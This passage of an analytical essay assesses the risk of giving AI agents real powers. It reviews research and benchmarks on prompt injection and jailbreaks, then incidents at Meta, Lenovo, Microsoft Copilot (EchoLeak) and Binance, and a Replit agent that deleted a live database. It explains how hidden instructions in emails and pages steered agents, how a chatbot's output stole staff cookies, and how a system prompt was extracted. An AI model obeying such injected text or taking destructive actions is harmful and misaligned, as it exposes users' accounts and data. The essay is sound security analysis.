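*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that screen a model's prompts or responses from outside. Its main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are coded messages that are quick to write but take a set amount of computing to open.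 The model has time to open the message and follow the instructions inside, but the filter does not. A second theorem is that, for some model and some measure of harm, no efficient filter can recognize harmful responses, even with more computing time than the model has.

Both proofs assume that time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe. More importantly, they concern models built for the purpose, and Ball and colleagues concede that theirs may behave in a "contrived" way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when thieves used a supposedly theoretical flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal more than $60 million. This is a good reason not to assume that a filter will catch everything, but it does not show that any model on the market has the weakness.

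Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe is too strong for tool calls. They acknowledge that filtering responses is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. Judging whether a business plan will hurt someone is hard, but a reference monitor that matches account numbers needs only one comparison, and their theorem does not rule it out.

Pant and colleagues come closest to addressing written instructions. They ask whether a model's decisions to refuse or to call a tool can depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded or phrased. Their theorem is that nothing inside a model can guarantee this if the model processes trusted and untrusted text together. The same request can be encoded in practically endless ways, training covers a finite number of them, and nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the rest the same way.

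This shows that good results in training do not guarantee the property. It does not show that the property must fail for some version of the request, as Pant and colleagues conclude, because a model might respond correctly to versions nobody has tested. In their small experiment, two models resisted all five injection attempts. The theorem also explicitly exempts systems in which software outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

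The stronger claim, that attackers will always find a way through, is a conjecture, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, labels it as one. The evidence for it is that attackers have long defeated such defenses, first in image recognition and then in language models. This record is a good reason to expect more failures, but it can't show that they will continue forever or remain frequent enough to matter. Step 2 of the argument is only that nobody can rely on the weakness disappearing. For models that process instructions and data together, the lack of any guarantee is enough to support that.

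### Separate channels inside the model

Some researchers have tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model. Two well-known defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, reserve special markers for that boundary and filter them out of untrusted text. StruQ trains the model on injected instructions paired with correct responses that ignore them, while *SecAlign* (2024) trains it to prefer the response that follows the trusted instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction.

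In their developers' tests, both cut the success rate of simple attacks to nearly zero, and SecAlign did much better than StruQ against computer-optimized attacks. However, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that these success rates were measured mainly with a single injected instruction, and its wider range of tests gave markedly different results for the optimized attacks. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) then broke defenses of this type with attacks that exploit access to the model's internal workings. A stranger in the retailer's chat window would have that access only if the retailer used an open-weight model.

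Newer training methods make the ranking of instructions finer or stricter. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels: the platform's rules, the operator's prompt, each user's settings, the user's message, and data. *HIPO* (2026) makes compliance with the system prompt a condition that training must meet before improving how well the model serves the user. The condition applies to average scores during training, which is much weaker than guaranteeing compliance in every future conversation, though the paper uses the word "guarantee".

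*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model's design as well as its training. In an ordinary model, a word starts out as the same list of numbers, called its embedding, wherever it appears. ASIDE rotates the embedding by 90 degrees if the word belongs to data, so "refund" in a product review has a different embedding from "refund" in the system prompt. The surrounding software labels which text is data, and an attacker cannot change that label by typing a marker.

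Zverev and colleagues applied this to six open models and trained them on ordinary examples without any attacks. The models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher on a test of whether they carried out instructions only where they were supposed to, and they remained about as useful as before. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave injected text the embeddings of instructions instead of data. The model then obeyed it almost twice as often.

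ASIDE lowered the average success rate on all four sets of indirect attacks, for example from 14.7% to 4.9% on one and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. It helped less against users who attacked the system prompt directly, and on one of those tests it made no difference. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem does not cover, but these results show that attacks can still succeed against a model with that separation. ASIDE labels the data reliably, but the labeled data enters the same weighted sum, and the model still has to learn what to do with the label. The models were small and the tests lasted a single turn, so a leading developer might get better results with the same idea.

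Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave two problems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that false data can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. For example, an agent that copies the bank details from a convincing fake invoice into a payment will send money to a fraudster. The paper also notes that useful agents must follow some instructions they find while working, such as those on a web page that explains how to use a service, so a rule never to obey data would stop them from doing part of their job.

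The other problem is someone who impersonates one of the retailer's customers. Separating instructions from data does not help the agent tell this impostor from the account's owner, because customers are supposed to give the agent instructions.

### Human staff and written rules

A skeptic may object that written instructions don't bind people either, since support staff sometimes change addresses for impostors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* itself treats people as a weak point, because users approve requests they don't understand and administrators grant overly broad permissions. If staff are allowed to change addresses even though they make mistakes, the lack of a guarantee that a model will follow its instructions can't by itself disqualify the model.

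The objection defeats any version of the argument in which a component must be impossible to fool before it can touch a sensitive system. But careful companies don't rely on a written handbook alone. They may set refund limits in the software staff use, or require a second person to approve large payments, for the same reason that the retailer might put a reference monitor in front of its agent.

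People and models also respond differently to persistence. In Guo and colleagues' test, a single attempt against the better-trained model worked only about 0.4% of the time, but attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task. A clerk who heard from the same impostor 52 times would probably become suspicious. A model that starts each conversation afresh can't take earlier attempts into account unless the software around it tracks them. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, and their failures can reveal them.

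## How often do attacks on the newest models succeed?

The best models now rarely follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page. The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of about 1,800 such attacks, selected because they worked on a range of models. It ran them against Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 1.0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a nearly identical set of attacks.

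The Fable 5.1 card also reports a much worse result. An automated attacker given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios succeeded at least once in 31 of them.

Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 in both tests without the guards it has built to catch injections. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the model alone might do worse than 8.5%.

Both developers have released newer models since. Claude Opus 5.5, from late September 2026, did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the cheaper Haiku 5.5, which a retailer might choose for routine support, also improved. But progress has not been steady. Researchers cited in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos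 5* noted that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline.

### One competition, counted three ways

Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions. In one, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to fool 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported 8,648 successes in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

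Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary job, such as checking a user's inbox for urgent messages. The participant controlled part of something the agent would read, such as a marketing email, and had to use it to make the agent do something specific and harmful. In the inbox scenario, the participant had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. The agent's final reply to the user also had to show no sign of the attack.

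Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts. But at least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%) of the 37 scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used for these results, and against Gemini in all 37.

The remaining measure is how often attacks succeed within a set number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

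A simple formula links these counts if every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 4.7%, the formula predicts a success rate of about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were lower, especially at 100, because some targets are much harder than others. For example, if an attacker always succeeds in one scenario and never in another, the average success rate per attempt is 50%, and the formula predicts near-certain success within ten attempts. But all ten attempts fail in the second scenario, so the average stays at 50%.

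The formula therefore overestimates the danger when successes cluster in a few easy scenarios. It can underestimate the danger if *p* is measured on an attacker's first attempts and the attacker improves with practice. An operator that knows only the average rate cannot tell whether its own agent is one of the easy targets.

### How generous was the Arena?

The participants had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. They could see the agent's conversation with the user so far, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

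This is a reasonable description of the conditions, but harm can be more common than the rates suggest, because an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria in about half of those. If the retailer's agent hands over a customer's account, the customer has lost it even if the agent then reports what it did.

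The result also depends on who took part. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on it, and a better attacker could have done more damage under the same rules. The Arena did not test attackers who can continue the conversation after seeing the agent's response, and they might also do better.

Operators cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with its score on a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak relationship that could have been due to chance. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2, although the two models had similar science scores. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

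### A fixed list of attacks

The benchmark in the Fable 5.1 card reuses attacks from competitions like this one, in 37 scenarios. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. The best model from another developer in Anthropic's comparison was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is 8.5%, slightly lower than Gemini's and much lower than the 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

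Fable 5.1's rate is based on only five successes in about 7,100 attempts. Most of the successful attacks were in scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen, and the rate in tool-use scenarios rounded to 0.0%. The tool-use result is the most encouraging one for the retailer's agent, which works through tools.

But the attackers wrote these instructions for other models. Anthropic leaves out models that the attackers targeted directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than models that nobody targeted. This makes the comparison fairer, but the benchmark then measures how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks designed for other models. In the Arena, such attacks often failed against stronger models. None of the benchmark attacks that had fooled the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

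The choice of attacks also affects the score. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the success rate of attacks on it within 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate for Opus 5 was 4.8% in the later Fable 5.1 card, after Gray Swan had supplied nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks for the comparison. The testing arrangements had also changed, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

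The developers may also have prepared for some of the attacks. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks that worked on that developer's models, so that it can make later models more resistant. A good score on old attacks is therefore weaker evidence that a model will resist new ones.

### An attacker that learns

The coding test used Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan that improves by practice. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios with earlier Claude models as the targets, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before acting and had no guards against injection. Each attacker had 200 attempts per scenario.

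| Model | First attacker: attempts | First attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

If the attempts on Fable 5.1 had been independent, each with a 9.26% chance of success, the chance of all 200 failing in a given scenario would have been about one in 270 million. The first attacker should therefore have succeeded in all 40 scenarios, but it failed in nine. The pattern is similar for the other models. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives about 18 scenarios with a successful attack, but there were only seven. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others for this attacker, though most of the hard ones were no longer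 hard for the better attacker that Gray Swan trained later.

Much of the result for Fable 5.1 comes from an older model. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests, and when one flags a request, an older model answers instead. In the first coding test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. The attacker succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also had no success on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

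These zeros are impressive, but Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the classifiers had let through, and those may have contained weaker attacks. An operator that uses Fable 5.1 also gets the older model. A classifier meant to prevent one kind of misuse had made the product easier to attack in another way. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5.1 in both the coding test and the benchmark, so the substitution cannot explain the whole difference between their results. Opus 4.8 answered 1,653 attack attempts from the benchmark's fixed list, mostly in coding scenarios, and one succeeded (0.06%). The first trained attacker succeeded against the same model at a rate more than 150 times as high.

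Sonnet 5 gives a cleaner comparison because no other model answered in its place in the first test. Replacing the first attacker with the stronger one, with the same scenarios and number of attempts, raised the success rate from 0.3% to 19.47%, so a reader who saw only the first result would have thought Sonnet 5 nearly immune.

Training an attacker does not always produce such results. Gray Swan used Shade to attack Fable 5.1 in 14 scenarios where the agent operated a computer through its screen, and only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, one of them against the substitute model. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 in a web browser, using attacks first developed against Opus 4.7. It made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and 2.64% of the attempts succeeded. The successes were confined to ten scenarios, whereas about 26 would have had at least one if every attempt had independently had the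 same chance of success. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

Security researchers had already shown that testing with weak attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they adapted their attacks to twelve published defenses and defeated most of them. Dziemian and colleagues note that such attacks easily got past defenses with reported attack success rates of 0%. The models that Nasr and colleagues tested are now out of date, so the retailer can't use their results to estimate how often attacks on its agent will work. The lesson about testing still applies, and Anthropic cites their paper as a reason not to rely on fixed lists of attacks.

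Anthropic argues that its own coding test favors the attacker too much, because the attacker practices on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This argument is good for an agent that works inside a company but weaker for a public chatbot, because anyone can open the chat window and practice on the real target. An attacker who knows which model the retailer uses could also pay the developer for access to it, build a copy of the chatbot, and make most of the failed attempts where the retailer cannot see them.

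### Customers who attack the chatbot themselves

In a direct attack, a user tries to override instructions from the operator or from OpenAI. OpenAI tests resistance to such attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. GPT-6 Astra failed to resist 0.01% of direct attacks and 0.21% of indirect ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones.

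If the retailer's agent resisted impostors as well as Astra resisted direct attacks, 3,000 attempts would compromise about 0.3 accounts on average, compared with 30 at the Chevrolet bot's rate. This large improvement weakens any argument that relies on the chatbots of 2023.

The result may well be worse in practice. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so Astra had already been trained against this kind of attacker. People may find methods that an automated attacker does not. Paid attackers still succeeded against GPT-5-Mini, a smaller and older model with similar training, on some tasks.

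An impostor may also succeed just by claiming to own the account, which the agent cannot check by itself, without overriding anything. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5. It was also less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. A new model can therefore be better at following the retailer's rule but worse at deciding whether a customer meets the rule's conditions.

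OpenAI tests jailbreaks over several turns for requests that are harmful whoever makes them. The attacking model adjusts its approach after each answer, and Astra passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models against attackers quite different from those used in its training. This is good evidence that its resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on, though the test covers dangerous assistance, not the misuse of a customer's account.

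Some harmful requests succeed without an elaborate attack. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with 61 malicious requests for a coding agent, including requests for malware, and repeated each ten times without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. The model refused 90.3% of the time. It refused 85.7% of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer. Opus 5.5 later refused malicious requests least often among the models compared in its card, but helped most with legitimate security work.

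These failure rates are far higher than those for injections on Gray Swan's benchmark. One likely reason is that an agent is supposed to help its user but has little reason to obey a stranger's text in a web page. Many security tools also have both legitimate and malicious uses, so a developer that makes a model refuse more malicious requests risks making it refuse more legitimate ones.

A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny published the instructions and tool definitions behind Anthropic's coding agent just over two hours after the release of Fable 5.2, the newest Claude model, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The text was more than 950,000 characters long, about 30 times the length of the system prompt Anthropic had published. Some of it may have come from the program rather than the model, because the coding agent runs partly on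 the user's own computer. The leak gave Pliny no power over anyone's account, but it shows that operators should not count on a system prompt staying secret and that skilled people start attacking a new model within hours of its release.

### What attackers gain from retrying and sharing

A low success rate protects an operator less if attackers can fail without consequence. At a rate of 0.01% per attempt, the formula gives an attacker about a 26% chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts, and about 63% in 10,000. The clustering in Gray Swan's tests suggests that the true chance is often lower, because some targets resist nearly every attack. But attackers also learn, and software can easily make thousands of attempts. In the Arena, the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and participants showed no sign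 of running out of ideas.

The operator can make retrying harder by limiting how many messages a customer may send and suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger failed tool calls. These measures help against an attacker who must practice on the retailer's own chatbot, but do little against one who already has a working attack.

Attacks succeed more often when people share them. An average over all attempts includes the failures made while searching for an attack that works, and the next person can skip those. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had first worked against, at least half worked again. Attacks on Opus 4.5 had originally succeeded about once in 200 attempts, but someone who copied a successful one would have needed about two attempts in the same scenario.

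Some attacks also transferred across scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues identified 63 nearly identical attacks, all by one participant, that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Switching to another developer's model after an attack becomes public may therefore not help, especially if the new model is less resistant.

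Anthropic's example of an injection is an email that tells an agent to forward a month of a company's internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the agent reading each inbox had a 0.1% chance of obeying, about one would forward its user's messages. If the attacker had first found an email that worked half the time on the agents' model, about 500 would.

Developers can train against an attack once they know about it, and operators can fix weak points in their own software, as Chipotle did. Neither helps customers who lose their accounts before anyone notices. The retailer may be able to tolerate an occasional successful attack on its parcel lookups while the developer trains against it, but for the address tool it needs to know how many accounts one working attack could reach in that time.

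## What has happened when steerable models held real powers?

In spring 2026, attackers used one method to take over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts in just over six weeks. They got in through an AI support assistant that Meta, Instagram's owner, had connected to its account-recovery system. That connection gave the assistant nearly the same power as the retailer's address tool.

Other AI tools with real powers have failed in different ways. Researchers got a Lenovo chatbot to expose the login sessions of support staff, and others found that hidden instructions could make Microsoft's office assistant leak private data. Hackers used an internal AI tool as a step in robbing the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with no attacker involved.

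One way to sort the causes is to ask whether a perfectly obedient model would have prevented the damage. Such a model would always follow its operator's instructions, follow its user's as far as the operator allows, and ignore everyone else's. It still couldn't tell whether the user was an impostor. If obedience would have prevented the damage, better training might prevent a repeat. Otherwise, the operator has to change something outside the model.

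### Meta's account-recovery assistant

Meta announced the assistant in December 2025 and promised "faster and simpler" recovery for people locked out of Facebook or Instagram, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Engadget also cites a 404 Media report that people on Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March 2026, so the assistant was apparently in use by then. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to April 17 and Meta's discovery of it to May 31.

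The attack took little skill. The attacker started a password reset for someone else's account, opened a chat with the assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address. After the attacker typed the code into the chat, the assistant offered a button for setting a new password. *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* (Paganini, 2026) reports that TechCrunch examined a video of the attack and confirmed that the code had reached the mailbox shown in it.

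Entering the code proved only that the person in the chat controlled the new address. In the retailer's version of mediated access, the code goes to the old address, which an impostor usually can't read. Meta's system also seems to have checked whether the user was near the owner's usual location. Location is poor evidence of identity because many people live in the same city, and attackers were able to fake it.

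Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for the attack spread on Telegram on the last weekend of May, and that attackers defaced two prominent accounts with pro-Iranian images. The accounts belonged to the Obama White House, which had not posted since 2017, and John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* also lists the beauty retailer Sephora as a victim. Other attackers wanted accounts with short names, which collectors will pay for. The people behind the Telegram video said the names they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars.

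Meta disabled the assistant on May 31 and canceled the reset links that attackers had obtained. It also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity and choose new passwords. These steps could return accounts to their owners, but intruders could already have read private messages and seen the owners' phone numbers, dates of birth and linked accounts. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, intruders had looked at.

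Pixel Envy's *Meta Says A.I.-assisted Account Hijackings Began in April* found the length of the campaign more notable than the number of accounts. The length affects the number, because a method that works on one account works on the next until somebody stops it. The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day over the 44 days between the dates in Maine's listing. Meta discovered the problem the day the instructions began to circulate widely, so the attackers might have continued longer if they had been more discreet.

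### What the number counts

Reports differ on whether 20,225 is a minimum or a maximum. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which broke the news of the notice, put the number at "at least" 20,225. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) also said "at least" in one paragraph but called the figure an upper bound in another.

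The term "upper bound" comes from Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, where the company counted 37 users. Meta included an account if someone had reset its password through the assistant, its owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, and an unauthorized person had probably logged in. Some of those logins may have been by genuine owners who had used the assistant as Meta intended, so the true number of takeovers may be smaller.

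Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Reports differ on how completely it protected accounts. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers said their method failed on every account that had it. Paganini wrote that such accounts "largely" resisted, which allows for exceptions, but described none. Engadget corrected its article on June 10 to make clear that attackers had targeted protected accounts with password resets but had not taken them over.

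These reports are compatible if the assistant would start a reset for any account and two-factor authentication then stopped the attacker from logging in, which is Meta's explanation. The 20,225 figure can't confirm this because Meta left accounts with two-factor authentication out of the count, including any whose owners suffered only an unwanted reset.

Two-factor authentication provides some of the best evidence in the case. Attackers made the same request to the same assistant about accounts with and without it, and the assistant complied for both. They got into the accounts without it, but apparently not into those where ordinary login software required a second check. They could not change that requirement through anything they typed to the assistant.

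### Was the model at fault?

Most early reports described attackers tricking a chatbot. Meta, however, wrote in its letter that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path", meaning another part of the software. When a user asked for a reset link, that software should have rejected the request if the address supplied differed from the one on file. Instead, it sent the link to whatever address the user had given.

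If this is right, nobody had to override the assistant's instructions. It did its job, which was to collect an address and pass on a request. An ordinary web form connected to the same faulty software would have given away the same accounts. The incident is then an example of the confused deputy problem, like the Tymshare compiler overwriting the billing file. The recovery system had authority over all accounts and used it on behalf of people who weren't entitled to access them.

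Meta had a reason to favor this explanation, since it sells AI products and had promoted the assistant as good for account security. But the explanation is unflattering, because it admits that a password-reset system did not compare two email addresses, and Meta gave it in a formal notice to state officials. The planned remedy is also consistent with the explanation. Before relaunching the assistant, Meta intends to repair the email check and review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Meta mentions no change to the model or its instructions in the notice.

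Many people need account recovery because they have lost access to their old email address. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog, Cybersecguru, which listed "relinking a lost email address" among the assistant's tasks. A rule that the address must match the one on file would exclude all those people. If Meta meant the assistant to help them, the assistant needed some other proof of ownership, and the letter doesn't describe one. Meta may have left part of the judgment about ownership to the model, in which case the model is more to blame than the letter suggests.

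In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) concluded that such chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this use, but he wrote the day before Meta sent its letter. If Meta's account is right, the case is weak evidence that models ignore their instructions, but much better evidence for step 3 of the argument, that whoever steers an agent can use all of its privileges. Meta seems to have intended mediated access, but the check on email addresses did not work, so the assistant had direct access in practice. The company didn't notice this for at least six weeks.

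### Lenovo: an answer that ran as code

In August 2025 researchers at Cybernews showed that Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, could expose the session cookies of the company's support staff. A session cookie is data that a browser keeps after someone logs in, so that the website recognizes them on the next page. Anyone who copies it can usually enter the site as that person without a password. Fisher (2025) reports in *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* that an attacker with a stolen cookie could have read live chats and perhaps past conversations.

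Cybernews used a single message to get Lena, Lenovo's ChatGPT-based chatbot, to include web-page code in its reply. A staff member's browser ran the code instead of displaying it as text, then sent the cookie to an outside server. Cybernews reported the flaw to Lenovo, which confirmed it and secured its systems. Fisher found no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

Lena could access cookies just by writing text, without a tool for reading them. Writing text is normally the safest thing a chatbot can do, but Lenovo's software treated Lena's answers as trustworthy. Lena therefore acquired some of the privileges of the staff member whose browser displayed the text. An operator who lists only the tools connected to a model would have missed this access.

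Websites that display strangers' comments have long had to remove or disable any code in them, for much the same reason that programmers keep a visitor's name separate from an SQL command. Lenovo could have treated Lena's answers the same way but didn't. Fisher recommends cleaning both what users send and what the chatbot returns, and says this could have prevented the flaw.

A perfectly obedient model would have helped only if Lenovo had thought to forbid such code, because a customer who asks for an answer in a particular format isn't obviously breaking a support bot's rules. If Lenovo's engineers had foreseen the danger well enough to write that rule, they could have disabled the code in the browser, which would have worked whatever the model produced.

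### EchoLeak and ShareLeak: instructions from a stranger

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions about a user's email and documents. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker exploit Copilot by sending the user an ordinary-looking email. Hackread's *You can't patch your way out of prompt injection* explains that when the user later asked Copilot about the inbox, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with the others, followed instructions hidden in it, and put private data where it would leave the company. The user did not have to click anything or even open the email. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and patched it.

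EchoLeak is a pure case of indirect prompt injection. The sender had no right to give Copilot instructions, and the user never asked Copilot to send the data anywhere. A perfectly obedient model would have treated the email as information to report and ignored the instructions in it.

But the attack also depended on Copilot having three privileges at once, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". It could read private mail, it took in mail from strangers, and its answers could include an image that loaded automatically from an outside server. Loading the image sent the data out, and nothing checked whether information from the inbox should go to that server. Such a check would have kept the data from leaving even if Copilot had still followed the hidden instructions.

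Some months later Capsule Security disclosed ShareLeak, a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Microsoft patched it too. According to Hackread, Capsule also found that an agent could still be steered toward exposing data through Outlook actions that its operator had authorized.

ShareLeak is harder to deal with because it uses an ability the agent needs. Microsoft could block images that load from a stranger's server, since few users would miss them, but an agent that handles email has to be able to send it. If its operator lets it write to any address, an attacker who steers it can use the same permission, and the software has no fixed rule for refusing.

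Hackread's article, an opinion piece by an engineer who builds AI tools for lawyers, treats the two flaws as proof that patches fix individual exploits but not the whole category. Two flaws in separate products are weak evidence for so general a claim, though the lack of any guarantee inside the model also supports it. The article also calls EchoLeak a data breach "in production". Aim Security found it in a product that companies were using, but the article names no customer who lost data to it. Both flaws are therefore evidence of what an attacker could have done.

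### Binance: one step in a $6.3 billion theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by November 3, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Binance promised to cover all customers' losses.

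*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the most detailed account of Binance's own report, which traces the attack back to June. An engineer on the team that looks after the wallets where the exchange holds cryptocurrency downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but by then the hackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they offered another engineer a fake job, interviewed him, and gave him a coding test containing malware, which he ran on his work computer.

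On October 20, working from the second engineer's computer, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to get control of the computers of two people who worked on the wallets. One was the engineer they had first targeted in June. His new computer held a token, a digital credential that let its holder deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the hackers logged in to the other person's computer, used the token to deploy their own software, and ran a script against the service that authorizes transfers from the wallets. They took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report, they were still removing funds nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance tried to lock down its systems.

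Constantin's opening sentence overstates the AI tool's part when it says the hackers used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets". The tool helped them move from one employee's computer to two others, and they emptied the wallets with a stolen credential and a script. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, made this point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argued that the other steps, including an "over-broad deployment permission", were familiar and that "none of it required a model". The only new element, in his view, was that the victim's own AI tool had helped the attackers.

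None of these accounts explains what the tool was, what it could reach, or how the hackers used it. They may have injected instructions into something it read, or they may have opened it on the engineer's computer and made requests in his name, as he did every day. A perfectly obedient model would have refused the injected instructions but carried out the direct requests, because it would have taken the hackers for its user. Direct requests seem more likely, since the hackers already controlled his machine, but Binance's published account doesn't settle which method they used.

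Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This suggests the tool could do more than it should have, although a company that has just lost billions may rebuild everything the thieves touched. It is impossible to work out the tool's share of the loss, because the hackers had spent five months on the operation and might have found another way to the wallet team. The token would also have worked for anyone who stole it, with or without AI.

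### Replit: a deleted database and no attacker

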